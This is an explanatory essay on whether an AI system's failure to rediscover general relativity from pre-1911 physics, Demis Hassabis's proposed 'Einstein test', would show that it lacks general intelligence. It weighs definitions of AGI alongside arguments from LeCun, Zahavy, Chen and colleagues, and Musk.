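# Does failing to rediscover general relativity show that an AI system lacks general intelligence?

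## The test and the reply to it

The Einstein test is a proposed test of artificial intelligence (AI). Testers would train an AI system only on what people had written before a great discovery in physics, then see whether the system could make the discovery itself. In the best-known version, the training material stops at 1911 and the discovery is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be remarkable, but people disagree about whether failure would show that the system lacks general intelligence.

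According to the first argument, a system that cannot get from the physics of 1911 to general relativity is not generally intelligent. Humans are the one clear example of general intelligence, and they took that step, so a machine that cannot take it with the same material must lack something that the human mind has.

The reply is that almost no human could derive general relativity from the physics of 1911 either. Surgeons, novelists and even most physicists would fail, yet they are generally intelligent. An AI system's failure therefore does not show that it lacks general intelligence.

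Both sides use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to perform well across many kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones, but they disagree about how many kinds and how well. The reply gives a good counterexample to the rule that anyone who fails to discover general relativity lacks general intelligence. But the first argument doesn't need that rule. Its defenders can compare the machine with the best that human minds have done, rather than with the surgeon. They would then have to explain why a machine must match Einstein to count as generally intelligent when the surgeon doesn't have to.

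### What Einstein found

In Isaac Newton's theory, gravity is a force by which every mass pulls on every other, with a strength proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The pull acts instantly over any distance, space is fixed, and time runs at the same rate for everyone. In general relativity, matter and energy curve spacetime (the three dimensions of space and the one of time), and a falling body follows the straightest path through it rather than being pulled by a force. The Earth circles the Sun because the straightest path through spacetime near the Sun winds around it. For slow bodies in weak gravity, the two theories make almost the same predictions, which is why Newton's served so well for two centuries. But unlike Newton's theory, general relativity predicts that a clock at the foot of a mountain runs slower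 than one at the top, that changes in gravity travel at the speed of light, and that the Sun bends starlight by twice the angle calculated from Newton's principles. It also accounts for a small drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 seconds of arc per century, that astronomers had known about for decades but could not explain.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, made the test famous. On 17 February 2026, at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, the moderator asked him what capability would make him say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI is a machine with general intelligence, by whatever standard the speaker has in mind. According to the institute's transcript, *Fireside Chat* (2026), Hassabis said he would look for a test such as "training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of say 1911" and then seeing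 whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. (The transcript says 1950, an obvious slip.) Hassabis thought the machines of the day could not pass and that success was still a few years off.

He repeated the idea the next day at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on the news agencies EFE and Agerpres. There he compared current systems to experts with an encyclopaedic memory and said they solve existing problems but do not produce new scientific hypotheses of Einstein's calibre.

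The systems he had in mind are mostly built around language models. A language model is a program that takes some text and estimates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Its developers start with a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which at first produce gibberish. They run huge amounts of text through the program and adjust the parameters a little at a time, so that the words that actually came next get higher probabilities. To generate text, the program picks a next word, adds it to the text, and repeats. Further training turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and works through problems.

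A language model's training data includes no text written after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. Every model has one because its developers must stop collecting text at some point. For the Einstein test, they would have to set the cutoff more than a century earlier than usual, because a model trained on Einstein's papers or a modern physics textbook can recite the equations of general relativity, which shows only that it has memorized them. Telling a present-day model to pretend that the year is 1911 doesn't help, because the model still has everything it learned in training. The testers have to train a new model from scratch on old text and keep later knowledge out of that text. A single misdated textbook, or a modern editor's footnote in an old volume, could give the answer away. Such leaks are called contamination. Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* reports that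 researchers have begun to test models trained only on historical material.

### Other versions

Hassabis has proposed several versions of the test, some harder than others. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an earlier, looser version in which he asks whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. This version gives no cutoff year, and "relativity" could mean special or general relativity.

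In May 2026, in an interview around Google's annual developer conference, Demis Hassabis moved the cutoff to 1901 and changed the target to special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905 and which does not cover gravity. The theory starts from the principle that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers in steady motion. It follows that observers moving relative to one another will disagree about lengths and times. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business and technology site, recounts how much of the puzzle was already known by 1901. In Newton's mechanics speeds add up, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism give light one fixed speed. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had also looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light waves, and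 had not found the effect they expected. The essayist predicts that a model would spot the contradiction but fail to draw Einstein's conclusion.

Both versions allow four years between the cutoff and the discovery, but the machine starts with different knowledge in each. With a 1911 cutoff, its training data includes special relativity and six years of other physicists' work on it, and it must extend the theory to gravity. With a 1901 cutoff, it can ignore gravity but must give up absolute time unaided. A system might manage one and not the other. Hassabis seems not to have settled on either version. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he returned to the 1911 version in October.

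His forecasts have changed much more than his test. In January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away. In May he still broadly expected it around 2030 but thought 2029 possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Kanchwala reports that by October his estimate was two or three years.

Hassabis has not said whether someone would tell the system which problem to work on, how long it would have, how many attempts it could make, or how much of the theory it would need to produce. Whether someone chooses the problem for it matters most. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026), a short article in *Communications of the ACM*, proposes giving the system a curated body of knowledge from before a breakthrough and setting it the problems that led to the breakthrough. That design is workable, but it gives the system part of the discovery. In Bengaluru, Hassabis counted asking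 the right question as part of scientific "taste", which he thought was probably the hardest thing in science, and whoever selects the documents and the problem has already exercised a good deal of that taste.

Benrimoh and colleagues also want the test for a different purpose. They ask whether AI can produce transformative science, on the scale of relativity, evolution or quantum mechanics. A system that failed the test would have failed to do that, and the reply about surgeons and novelists would not apply, since nobody claims that surgeons as a rule produce transformative physics. The problem arises when the same failure is used to judge general intelligence. Below, "rediscovery test" means any test of this kind whose target is a known discovery, and "Einstein test" means one whose target is special or general relativity.

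### Which standard of general intelligence?

Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can. He gave his most demanding interpretation of this definition at Davos in January 2026, in an interview published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He insisted that "all" includes the ability to create a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did. Beyond these cognitive capabilities, he also included the physical skill of elite athletes.

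Others set a lower bar for AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of AI that is "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". He was making a forecast, but the phrase also works as a standard. Kanchwala compares it with Hassabis's definition and warns that the two differ. In a Comment in *Nature* that defends the reply, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

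These standards differ in how much they require and also in their comparison class, that is, whom the machine has to match. Suppose that a system gets a fair run at the 1911 test and really cannot find general relativity:

| Standard | Comparison class | Does the failure rule out AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| All cognitive capabilities humans have (Hassabis) | The best human in each field | Yes |
| Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks (Amodei) | Nearly everyone | No |
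| Almost all cognitive tasks a human can do (Chen and colleagues) | A typical adult, on the natural reading | No |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | People at their jobs | No |

Whether this failure rules out general intelligence depends largely on whether the definition requires a system to do "all" or "almost all" of what humans can do. If it requires "all", one thing that humans can do and the system cannot is enough to disqualify it. "Almost all" allows exceptions, and a feat that perhaps one person in history has performed is a natural one. The feat hardly matters under OpenAI's standard, which concerns economically valuable work, because theoretical physics is a very small part of the economy. Failure might still suggest weaknesses in work that does count, but that would be an inference from evidence rather than a consequence of the definition.

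It matters just as much which humans the machine is compared with. If "humans" meant typical adults, failing the test would not show that a machine lacked any of "the cognitive capabilities humans have", because a typical adult could not rediscover general relativity either. "A human can do it" can mean that some human once did it or that nearly anyone could. Hassabis needs the first meaning, and his critics rely on the second. The first argument therefore works only if general intelligence requires all human capabilities and these include the rarest achievements of the most gifted people. Hassabis openly accepts both conditions.

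Kantrowitz objected, asking Hassabis whether a machine that could do all those things would be a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost all areas. Hassabis said no, because individual humans had done them. He granted that such feats are rare, but said the architecture of the human brain makes them possible. He would reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems that can do what no human brain can, such as think in 14 dimensions.

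The answer is fair for each feat taken singly but less convincing for the whole list. Einstein found general relativity and Mozart wrote *Don Giovanni*, but nobody has done both, and a machine that matched the best human in every field would have a wider range than any human has ever had. Whether that counts as human-level intelligence or something beyond it depends on whether the machine is being compared with one person or with the whole species.

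Passing the test would not be enough to meet Hassabis's standard either, though some press reports misleadingly suggest it would. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes him as adding that if the system succeeds, "it's AGI", and The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) has much the same sentence. The Bengaluru transcript does not contain it, although The News International's quotation otherwise follows the transcript closely, including the slip about 1950. The addition is understandable, since Hassabis did call this a true test of whether we have a full AGI system, but it fits badly with his definition. In the same answer, he complained that systems which win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still stumble over simple sums when the question is worded differently, and said that a true general intelligence would not be so uneven. A machine that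 found general relativity but got simple sums wrong would therefore pass the Einstein test and still fall short of what he means by AGI.

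## The case that failure shows something is missing

Under Hassabis's definition, a machine that cannot find general relativity is not AGI. For people who reject that definition, there are three other arguments that the failure matters, based on the human brain, how much text language models are trained on, and how those models reason.

### The architecture argument

The human brain is the one known example of general intelligence. Its basic plan is the same in everyone, so Einstein's discovery of general relativity shows what that plan allows. A machine as general as the brain should therefore be able, at least in principle, to make the same discovery. If it can't, its design lacks something that the brain's design has. The surgeon never discovered general relativity, but on this view she isn't a counterexample, because her brain has the same basic plan as Einstein's.

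A test shows what one machine did on one occasion, not what its design can do in principle. The surgeon would fail the same test even though nothing is wrong with the plan of her brain, and a machine might likewise fail because of its training, the time it had, or bad luck. A defender can reply that testers could train many models of one design on different selections of old text, give them plenty of time, and begin to suspect the design if every one of them failed. Human brains share a common plan, after all, and across very different lives they produced an Einstein. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on many failures, and Hassabis's proposal describes a single system.

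Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, rejects the argument's first premise. In December 2025, shortly before leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that humans only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly by a computer's standards because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible moves.

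Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but wrote that a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. As for chess, he thought it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented it at all.

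LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He argued that the brain may be equivalent to a Turing machine in theory, but is very inefficient at most computations and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions. Even ten yes-or-no inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different rules for answering yes or no to each combination, a number with 309 digits.

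Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't support the Einstein test. If generality means being able to compute anything given unlimited time and memory, then by his own account today's models already have it, and no failure in a finite test could show otherwise. The test makes sense only if generality means what a system can learn and do with realistic amounts of time, memory and data. Under that definition, LeCun's point about efficiency applies, and Einstein's success shows that human brains can do physics, but not that they can do everything.

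The architecture argument depends little on the word "general". If human intelligence is a collection of specialities, inventing physical theories is evidently one of them, and a machine that cannot do it lacks part of human intelligence. Such a machine would also fall short of the goal LeCun prefers to AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, proposes aiming instead for an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do. General relativity was surely important, so a machine that could never learn to make such discoveries would not meet that goal.

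Hassabis and LeCun also largely agree about existing machines. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos a month later, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI and LeCun denied that large language models were a path to it.

### The resources argument

Most people who fail to discover general relativity have reasons other than a lack of ability. A surgeon, for example, may never have studied Maxwell's equations or the geometry of curved surfaces. She has patients to see, she gets tired, and she may not care why Mercury's orbit drifts. None of these reasons applies to a language model. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) lists its advantages as a scientist: it has the vocabulary of every discipline at once, takes in new results quickly, and can explore many hypotheses in parallel. If a person had these advantages and still failed, we would start to doubt their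 ability. According to the resources argument, we should doubt the model's ability for the same reason.

Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) reprints a version of this argument that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put to Dario Amodei. Patel said that language models had memorized nearly all human knowledge, and asked why they had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice when facts from different areas of medicine pointed to a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the question, recalled joking in 2023 that the models had made such connections but nobody had asked them, though by 2025 he was less sure.

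Patel raised the question again in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an April 2025 interview with the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. His example was a man who noticed that magnesium deficiency affects the brain much as a migraine does, and so arrived at a treatment. Alexander replied that humans mostly miss the implications of what they know. Every English speaker knows the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", yet hardly anyone sees that they share an old root meaning luck or chance until they read it in an etymological dictionary. Connections are easy to check once someone has suggested them, but they are hard to find because a million facts make about 500 billion pairs, most of them worthless.

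Patel wasn't satisfied and cited the anthropologist David Anthony, who noticed that languages from India to Europe share words for "wheel", "cart" and "horse". Since those technologies are only about 6,000 years old, Anthony inferred that the languages trace back to a single group, and genetic evidence later pointed to the Yamnaya. Alexander answered that Anthony was a genius who had thought about the matter for years. He argued that such discoveries come from applying good heuristics (rules of thumb for deciding what is worth a look) again and again until one succeeds by luck.

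Alexander has the stronger argument, at least against the question as Patel first asked it. Patel had said that a moderately intelligent person would notice, but ordinary English speakers don't. It is a much weaker claim that a gifted specialist can do it after years of work. The migraine case also fits Alexander's account better than Patel's. Don Swanson, the information scientist who made the connection in 1988, found it by deliberately searching for links between bodies of medical literature that didn't cite each other, rather than simply noticing it because he had read a lot.

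But Alexander's reply mainly covers a model that nobody has asked to look for a discovery. In an Einstein test, someone would presumably give the model time to search and perhaps a well-chosen problem. If it still found nothing, the number of possible pairs would not explain the failure well, since Einstein faced the same number with a slower brain. Kokotajlo's explanation would still apply. He pointed out that developers train models to predict text, which does little to reward connecting distant facts. Patel thought the skill valuable enough for companies to train it, but Kokotajlo wondered how anyone would design the exercises.

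Models can also now make some new connections, whatever they still lack. Patel (2025), in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, wrote in November that Google's Gemini 3 was the first model he had used that found connections he had not anticipated, but this was in a sponsor's message and deserves little weight. Jeannot gives a better example. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős using tools from another field that nobody had thought to apply.

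The Einstein test also weakens the resources argument, because it takes away most of the resources. A model with a 1911 cutoff has far less training data than a modern one, so its developers could blame a failure on that. It may also lack a lasting memory. Hassabis complained, in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, that today's AI has a "goldfish brain" because it can search the internet but isn't changed by what it finds. Never tiring is less of an advantage than it seems if the model keeps forgetting its mistakes, which a physicist who spent eight years on gravity would remember.

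Einstein read far less than any language model, old or new, which is a good answer to the complaint about education. If a machine needs a modern library before it can reason well, that suggests something is missing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. This seems to me the most convincing form of the argument, but the evidence for it is how much models have to read, which we can find out without an Einstein test.

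### The mechanism argument

We can't learn what a failing machine would lack from the brain's design or from a model's wide reading, but several people have proposed answers. In his 2025 blog post *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, recalls that he got top marks all through school and could predict the exam questions, then found as a doctoral student that he was a mediocre researcher. He couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thinks language models are like the student he was, filling gaps between things people already know, while a discoverer asks what would follow if everyone were wrong. He told Fortune (2025) that great discoveries are usually the most interesting answer rather than the most likely one.

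Wolf's story is a better guide to science than to general intelligence. By his own account he was no Einstein, but nobody would conclude from this that he lacks general intelligence. His history is also a little slanted. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the polytechnic in Zurich, but Einstein was 16, younger than the usual candidates, and did very well in mathematics and physics.

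Jeannot has a similar worry: models recombine what they have read, whereas special relativity required physicists to abandon it. He leaves open whether models can do that. The contrast is less clean than it sounds. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had published the formula that converts one observer's time into another's,

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

where t and x are the time and place of an event for the first observer, v is the second observer's speed, and c is the speed of light. Henri Poincaré regarded t′ as a fictitious time. Einstein kept the formula and took t′ to be simply the time. He abandoned absolute time, but he did it with materials that were already in print.

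Tom Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, offers the most exact diagnosis. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in dividing inference into three kinds. Astronomy has examples of each:

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A rule and a case | A result | Use Newton's law and the positions of the known planets to calculate the path of Uranus |
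| Induction | Cases and their results | A rule | Use the planets' distances and periods to find the formula that links them |
| Abduction | A rule and a surprising result | A case, or a new rule, that would explain the result | Uranus strays from its calculated path, so guess that an unseen planet is pulling on it |

Zahavy holds that language models have mastered induction and are fast mastering deduction, but that their structure makes them incapable of the abductive "jump" to new axioms. Abduction means guessing at an explanation for what has been observed. Of the three kinds of reasoning, only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Astronomers found Neptune by guessing that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, but the same kind of guess about Mercury led them to propose Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

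Zahavy's case study is general relativity, and he begins with why Einstein wanted a new theory. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly, which did not fit with Maxwell's electromagnetism, where forces act through fields. Zahavy thinks a current model could spot this clash, much as it spots a bug in a program. Induction could not have resolved it, because the data gave hardly any sign that Newton was wrong. The only known anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and it might well have explained the drift by positing an unseen planet, Vulcan, rather than curved spacetime.

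For Zahavy, the jump was the equivalence principle. Newton's physics gives a body two kinds of mass. Inertial mass, mᵢ, measures how hard the body is to accelerate, and gravitational mass, m_g, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body obeys mᵢa = m_g g, where a is its acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. If the two masses are equal, they cancel, and everything falls at the same rate. Experiments had confirmed the equality to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory didn't explain it. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, and they seem to fall together whatever they are made of. He can't distinguish this from gravity. Einstein concluded that the two situations are physically equivalent, and so treated the equality of the two masses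 as a matter of principle instead of a coincidence.

Zahavy argues that Einstein reached his physical assumptions by simulating a bodily sensation, without words, and that a language model has no sensations to simulate. He regards the rest as mostly deduction, and thinks a modern model given those assumptions could plausibly derive the field equations and even catch the mistake that delayed Einstein for two years. To supply the missing step, he recommends world models, which are simulated environments that an AI system can act in. For example, the system could cut the cable of a simulated lift and observe what happens.

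This is a position paper with no experiment, and parts of it are weaker than its confident title suggests. The point about prediction error confuses predicting text, which is how a language model learns, with predicting the positions of planets. The physics text of the time was full of arguments about the ether and action at a distance, and a model could learn from those however well Newton's law fitted the sky. Zahavy also says that an abductive leap is needed to solve the puzzles of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from two to five examples. By his own account, then, a language model that solves them is performing abduction. He can still say that it lacks the kind of abduction that works through imagined physical action.

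Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, think Einstein's jump didn't need that kind of imagining, and they offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck was trying to explain the spectrum of light from a hot body. Classical physics implied that the body should give off more and more energy at higher frequencies, without limit. Planck assumed instead that matter exchanges energy with light only in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a new constant. This assumption gave the right spectrum, and he didn't have to imagine himself as a packet of energy to arrive at it.

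Balani and Panda also report objections from two other critics. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that the equations can be reached without the elevator thought experiment, but quantum field theory did not exist in 1911, so a machine in the Einstein test couldn't use this route. Farmer makes a more useful objection, arguing that some abduction consists in recognizing that two separately developed structures are the same, and that a diagram can reveal this without any bodily experience. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass looks like a case of this.

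Balani and Panda attribute the failure to the lack of physical consequences when a language model is wrong. Its parameters stay fixed while it answers, so an error puts no physical pressure on it to give up a rule. They cite results in which accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as tasks got harder, while the spread of the model's output probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, hardly changed. Being about as confident when wrong as when right is a real defect, but it doesn't show that physical consequences are the cure, since Planck's brain would have worked just as well if his theory of radiation had been false.

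Their account of Planck is also doubtful. By October 1900 he had a formula that fitted new measurements from Berlin, and he then looked for assumptions that would yield it. This contradicts their claim that he had no dataset to compress. The prediction of infinite energy, which they say forced him to act, seems to have played little part. Planck's case is still a good counterexample to Zahavy, since he found a new axiom without any bodily simulation, but it is a poor example of an error too serious to tolerate.

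### A mathematical limit on discovery?

A proof would be stronger evidence than competing interpretations of Einstein and Planck, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on what a model can be expected to discover. Its theorems concern monofacts, statements that occur exactly once in the training data. The idea comes from an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist sees many species only once on a long expedition, there are probably many more she hasn't seen. Similarly, a high proportion of monofacts suggests that many truths are missing from the data, and discoveries have to come from those missing truths.

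They divide the statements absent from the data into a small frontier of plausible conjectures, each with a probability between α and β of being true, and a vast remainder that is almost entirely false. With high probability, the expected share of a model's output that consists of discoveries is then at most

β × (monofact rate + calibration error + sampling error).

Calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies of the kinds of statement it makes. Sampling error shrinks as the number of documents grows. The share of discoveries in the model's output also has a floor of roughly α × (1 − leakage) × (monofact rate − calibration error), less some small corrections. Leakage is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. As an invented example, if the monofact rate is 20%, β is 0.5, α is 0.1, leakage is 0.5 and the errors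 are ignored, between 1% and 10% of what the model generates should be discoveries.

The proof assumes that each document contains one statement, that the training data contains only truths, and that falsehoods vastly outnumber truths among the unseen statements outside the frontier. It also assumes that calibration doesn't group frontier conjectures with statements the model has already seen. The texts available in 1911 violate the assumption about truth because they are full of claims about the ether and absolute time, so the theorems don't apply to the Einstein test as they stand.

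Even where these results apply, they don't prove that language models can't make discoveries, because the floor is above zero whenever there are enough monofacts and the errors are small. The results hold for any model, however it reasons, so they can't show that abduction is missing. They limit how often discoveries turn up in a model's output, not what a system could find by generating millions of statements and checking them. They also count every new truth alike, whether it is a chemical formula or a theory of gravity. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, and nobody knows whether general relativity lay on the frontier in 1911 or far outside it.

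Their experiments are more informative. They trained two openly available models to name a material from its chemical elements, its required properties and a description of its crystal structure that left out the composition. They then tested the models on materials that entered a database after the training data ended. The models named more of these materials correctly when a larger share of the training examples came from chemical systems that appeared only once. The pattern also held in a second task, editing DNA sequences, and it held in the materials task when the variety of chemical systems stayed the same. But models trained only on DNA did much worse at materials, and monofacts no longer helped them. The experimenters supplied the question in both tasks, so Wolf could fairly call this gap-filling. Still, the results show that what a model has read affects what it can find, so its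 training data could also explain why it fails an Einstein test.

There are now many explanations for why a language model would fail the test. Zahavy would blame a lack of physical imagination, Balani and Panda a lack of consequences for error, Wolf too much obedience, and Kokotajlo the training. All of them would expect the model to fail, so we could not learn from the failure which of them is right. If Zahavy has good independent grounds for his diagnosis, a failed test would illustrate it but not establish it.

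The popular version of the test, with a 1911 cutoff, illustrates Zahavy's claim poorly. Einstein had the thought behind the equivalence principle in 1907 and published it soon afterwards, so the training data could already include it. By Zahavy's account, that thought was the great jump, and much of what remained was deduction, which he expects models to manage. A test of his claim would need a cutoff before the end of 1907. Testers could then give some models the principle, let others experiment in a simulated world, and give a third group neither. If only the third group failed, Zahavy would have real evidence. If a model in that group found the principle from the old text alone, he would be wrong.

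## The case that the test asks too much

Suppose Zahavy is right, and a language model trained on the physics of Einstein's day cannot make Einstein's jump. Nearly everyone alive in 1911 failed to make it too, and nobody thinks the worse of them for it. Written out as an argument, the reply to the Einstein test has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Typical adults are generally intelligent.
2. A typical adult, given the physics of 1911, would fail to find general relativity.
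3. Therefore, failing to find general relativity does not entail a lack of general intelligence.

Failing the test entails a lack of general intelligence only if nothing generally intelligent could fail it. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and the premises imply that several billion people are counterexamples, because they are generally intelligent and would fail. The argument is valid, so anyone who still holds that failure entails a lack of general intelligence has to reject a premise.

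Few people would dispute the second premise. At least one person, LeCun, disputes the first, saying that humans have no general intelligence either. If he is right, the Einstein test is pointless, because Einstein lacked general intelligence too. Someone who applied Hassabis's standard to the actual abilities of individuals would also have to reject the first premise, since no individual can do everything that humans can do. The human brain would then be the one known example of general intelligence, even though no individual person was generally intelligent.

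This argument shows only that failing the Einstein test doesn't prove a system lacks general intelligence. Failure could still be evidence of that, even good evidence. Doctors who suspect dementia often ask the patient for today's date. Plenty of healthy people get it wrong, but doctors keep asking because people with dementia get it wrong more often. Similarly, how much a failed Einstein test should count depends on how much more often systems without general intelligence fail it than systems with general intelligence. The argument also doesn't show that a system that fails is generally intelligent, since a pocket calculator would fail as well as a surgeon.

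### The *Nature* Comment

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of the reply in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, where they make the larger claim that current large language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. The four researchers work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. *Nature* published their article in February 2026 as a Comment, a short opinion piece.

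They start by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and point out that "a human" is ambiguous. If it means the best human at each task, or an imaginary person who is competent at everything, no individual qualifies. If real people are to count as generally intelligent, the standard has to be something like an ordinary individual, who is good at many things and hopeless at others.

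Chen and colleagues say general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability. They set no exact threshold, which they think would be arbitrary, and instead judge what is enough by clear cases, such as a human, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't. Breadth means ability in several areas, including mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those areas, not just having something to say about them.

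Erika Johnson, who wrote about the Comment for the University of California, lists four things that its authors say general intelligence does not require. The first is perfection, since few people know everything even about their own specialty. The second is universal mastery, since nobody can do every cognitive task. The third is a humanlike mind, because the brain may be only one of many designs that would work. The fourth is superintelligence, which Chen thinks people often confuse with general intelligence.

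We don't say that a physicist lacks general intelligence because she can't match Einstein, and Chen and colleagues think that requiring a machine to rediscover relativity also sets the bar too high. If general intelligence doesn't require mastering everything, one missing ability can't disqualify a system by itself, however impressive that ability is. And if a generally intelligent mind can work differently from ours, a machine without Einstein's bodily imagination could still qualify, even if Zahavy is right that it needs that imagination to find the equivalence principle.

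The Comment is less successful when it deals with bodies directly. It cites Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, to show that intelligence doesn't depend on the ability to move. This is true, but it doesn't answer Zahavy, who was talking about imagining sensations. Hawking's illness took away his ability to move, but he kept his senses and his memories of about twenty years in a healthy body.

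Chen and colleagues also deny that general intelligence requires a system to set its own goals. They compare language models to an imagined oracle at Delphi that answers accurately, but only when asked. By that standard, testers could give the system the problem of gravity and still be testing general intelligence. Hassabis would object, because he thinks choosing the right question is part of the hardest thing in science.

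Since no single test can settle the matter, the Comment sorts the evidence into three levels:

| Level | Evidence | Do leading models reach it, according to the Comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and not required |

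For the lowest level, Johnson mentions a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The Einstein test belongs at the highest level. A system that failed it would lack the most demanding kind of evidence but keep any it had from the lower levels. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a remark that we credit individual people with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence" than current models already supply. We usually do so after talking with someone for a few minutes.

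Hassabis would reserve words like "superhuman" for what no human brain can do, and he is right on this small point, since Einstein did discover general relativity. But the argument still holds if the word only means "beyond nearly all humans". A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on a philosophy blog, suggested that someone could reasonably set the bar at peak human intelligence. That is reasonable, but a machine that missed that bar would have shown only that it lacked peak human intelligence, which nearly all humans lack too.

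One objection is that industry leaders set the standard by what would be profitable, and so demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries. That may explain why some definitions of AGI are popular, but it doesn't address Hassabis's reason for including Einstein, which is that he shows what the human brain can do. The test could still be too hard, even if no one had a commercial motive for making it so.

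The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out a more serious weakness in a comment at Daily Nous. The Comment defines AGI by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. If a machine's defenders can exclude any task it fails, they can say that any machine meets the "almost all" standard. They need a rule for which exceptions to allow, and the obvious one is that a machine may lack an ability if typical adults lack it too. That rule excuses a failure to discover general relativity, but not a failure to find one's way around a kitchen, which nearly every adult can do. The Comment's case against the Einstein test is therefore stronger than its case that AGI has already arrived.

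### Musk's objection

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Google DeepMind, replied to Hassabis that millions of copies of a system able to pass the test would be superintelligence. It takes decades to raise and educate a physicist, but developers can copy a program onto as many computers as they can afford. If one machine could discover general relativity, a million copies could soon be working on different problems. On this view, Hassabis sets the bar for AGI where superintelligence begins, and a machine that falls just short of it could still be AGI.

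Developers can copy any program, so if the possibility of copying turned human-level ability into superintelligence, no machine could count as merely human-level, wherever Hassabis put the bar. A million copies of a competent accountant would do more work than any accounting firm, but each copy would still be a competent accountant. Copies of one model also share the same training and may all make the same mistake, just as a million physicists who all believed in the ether might do no better than one.

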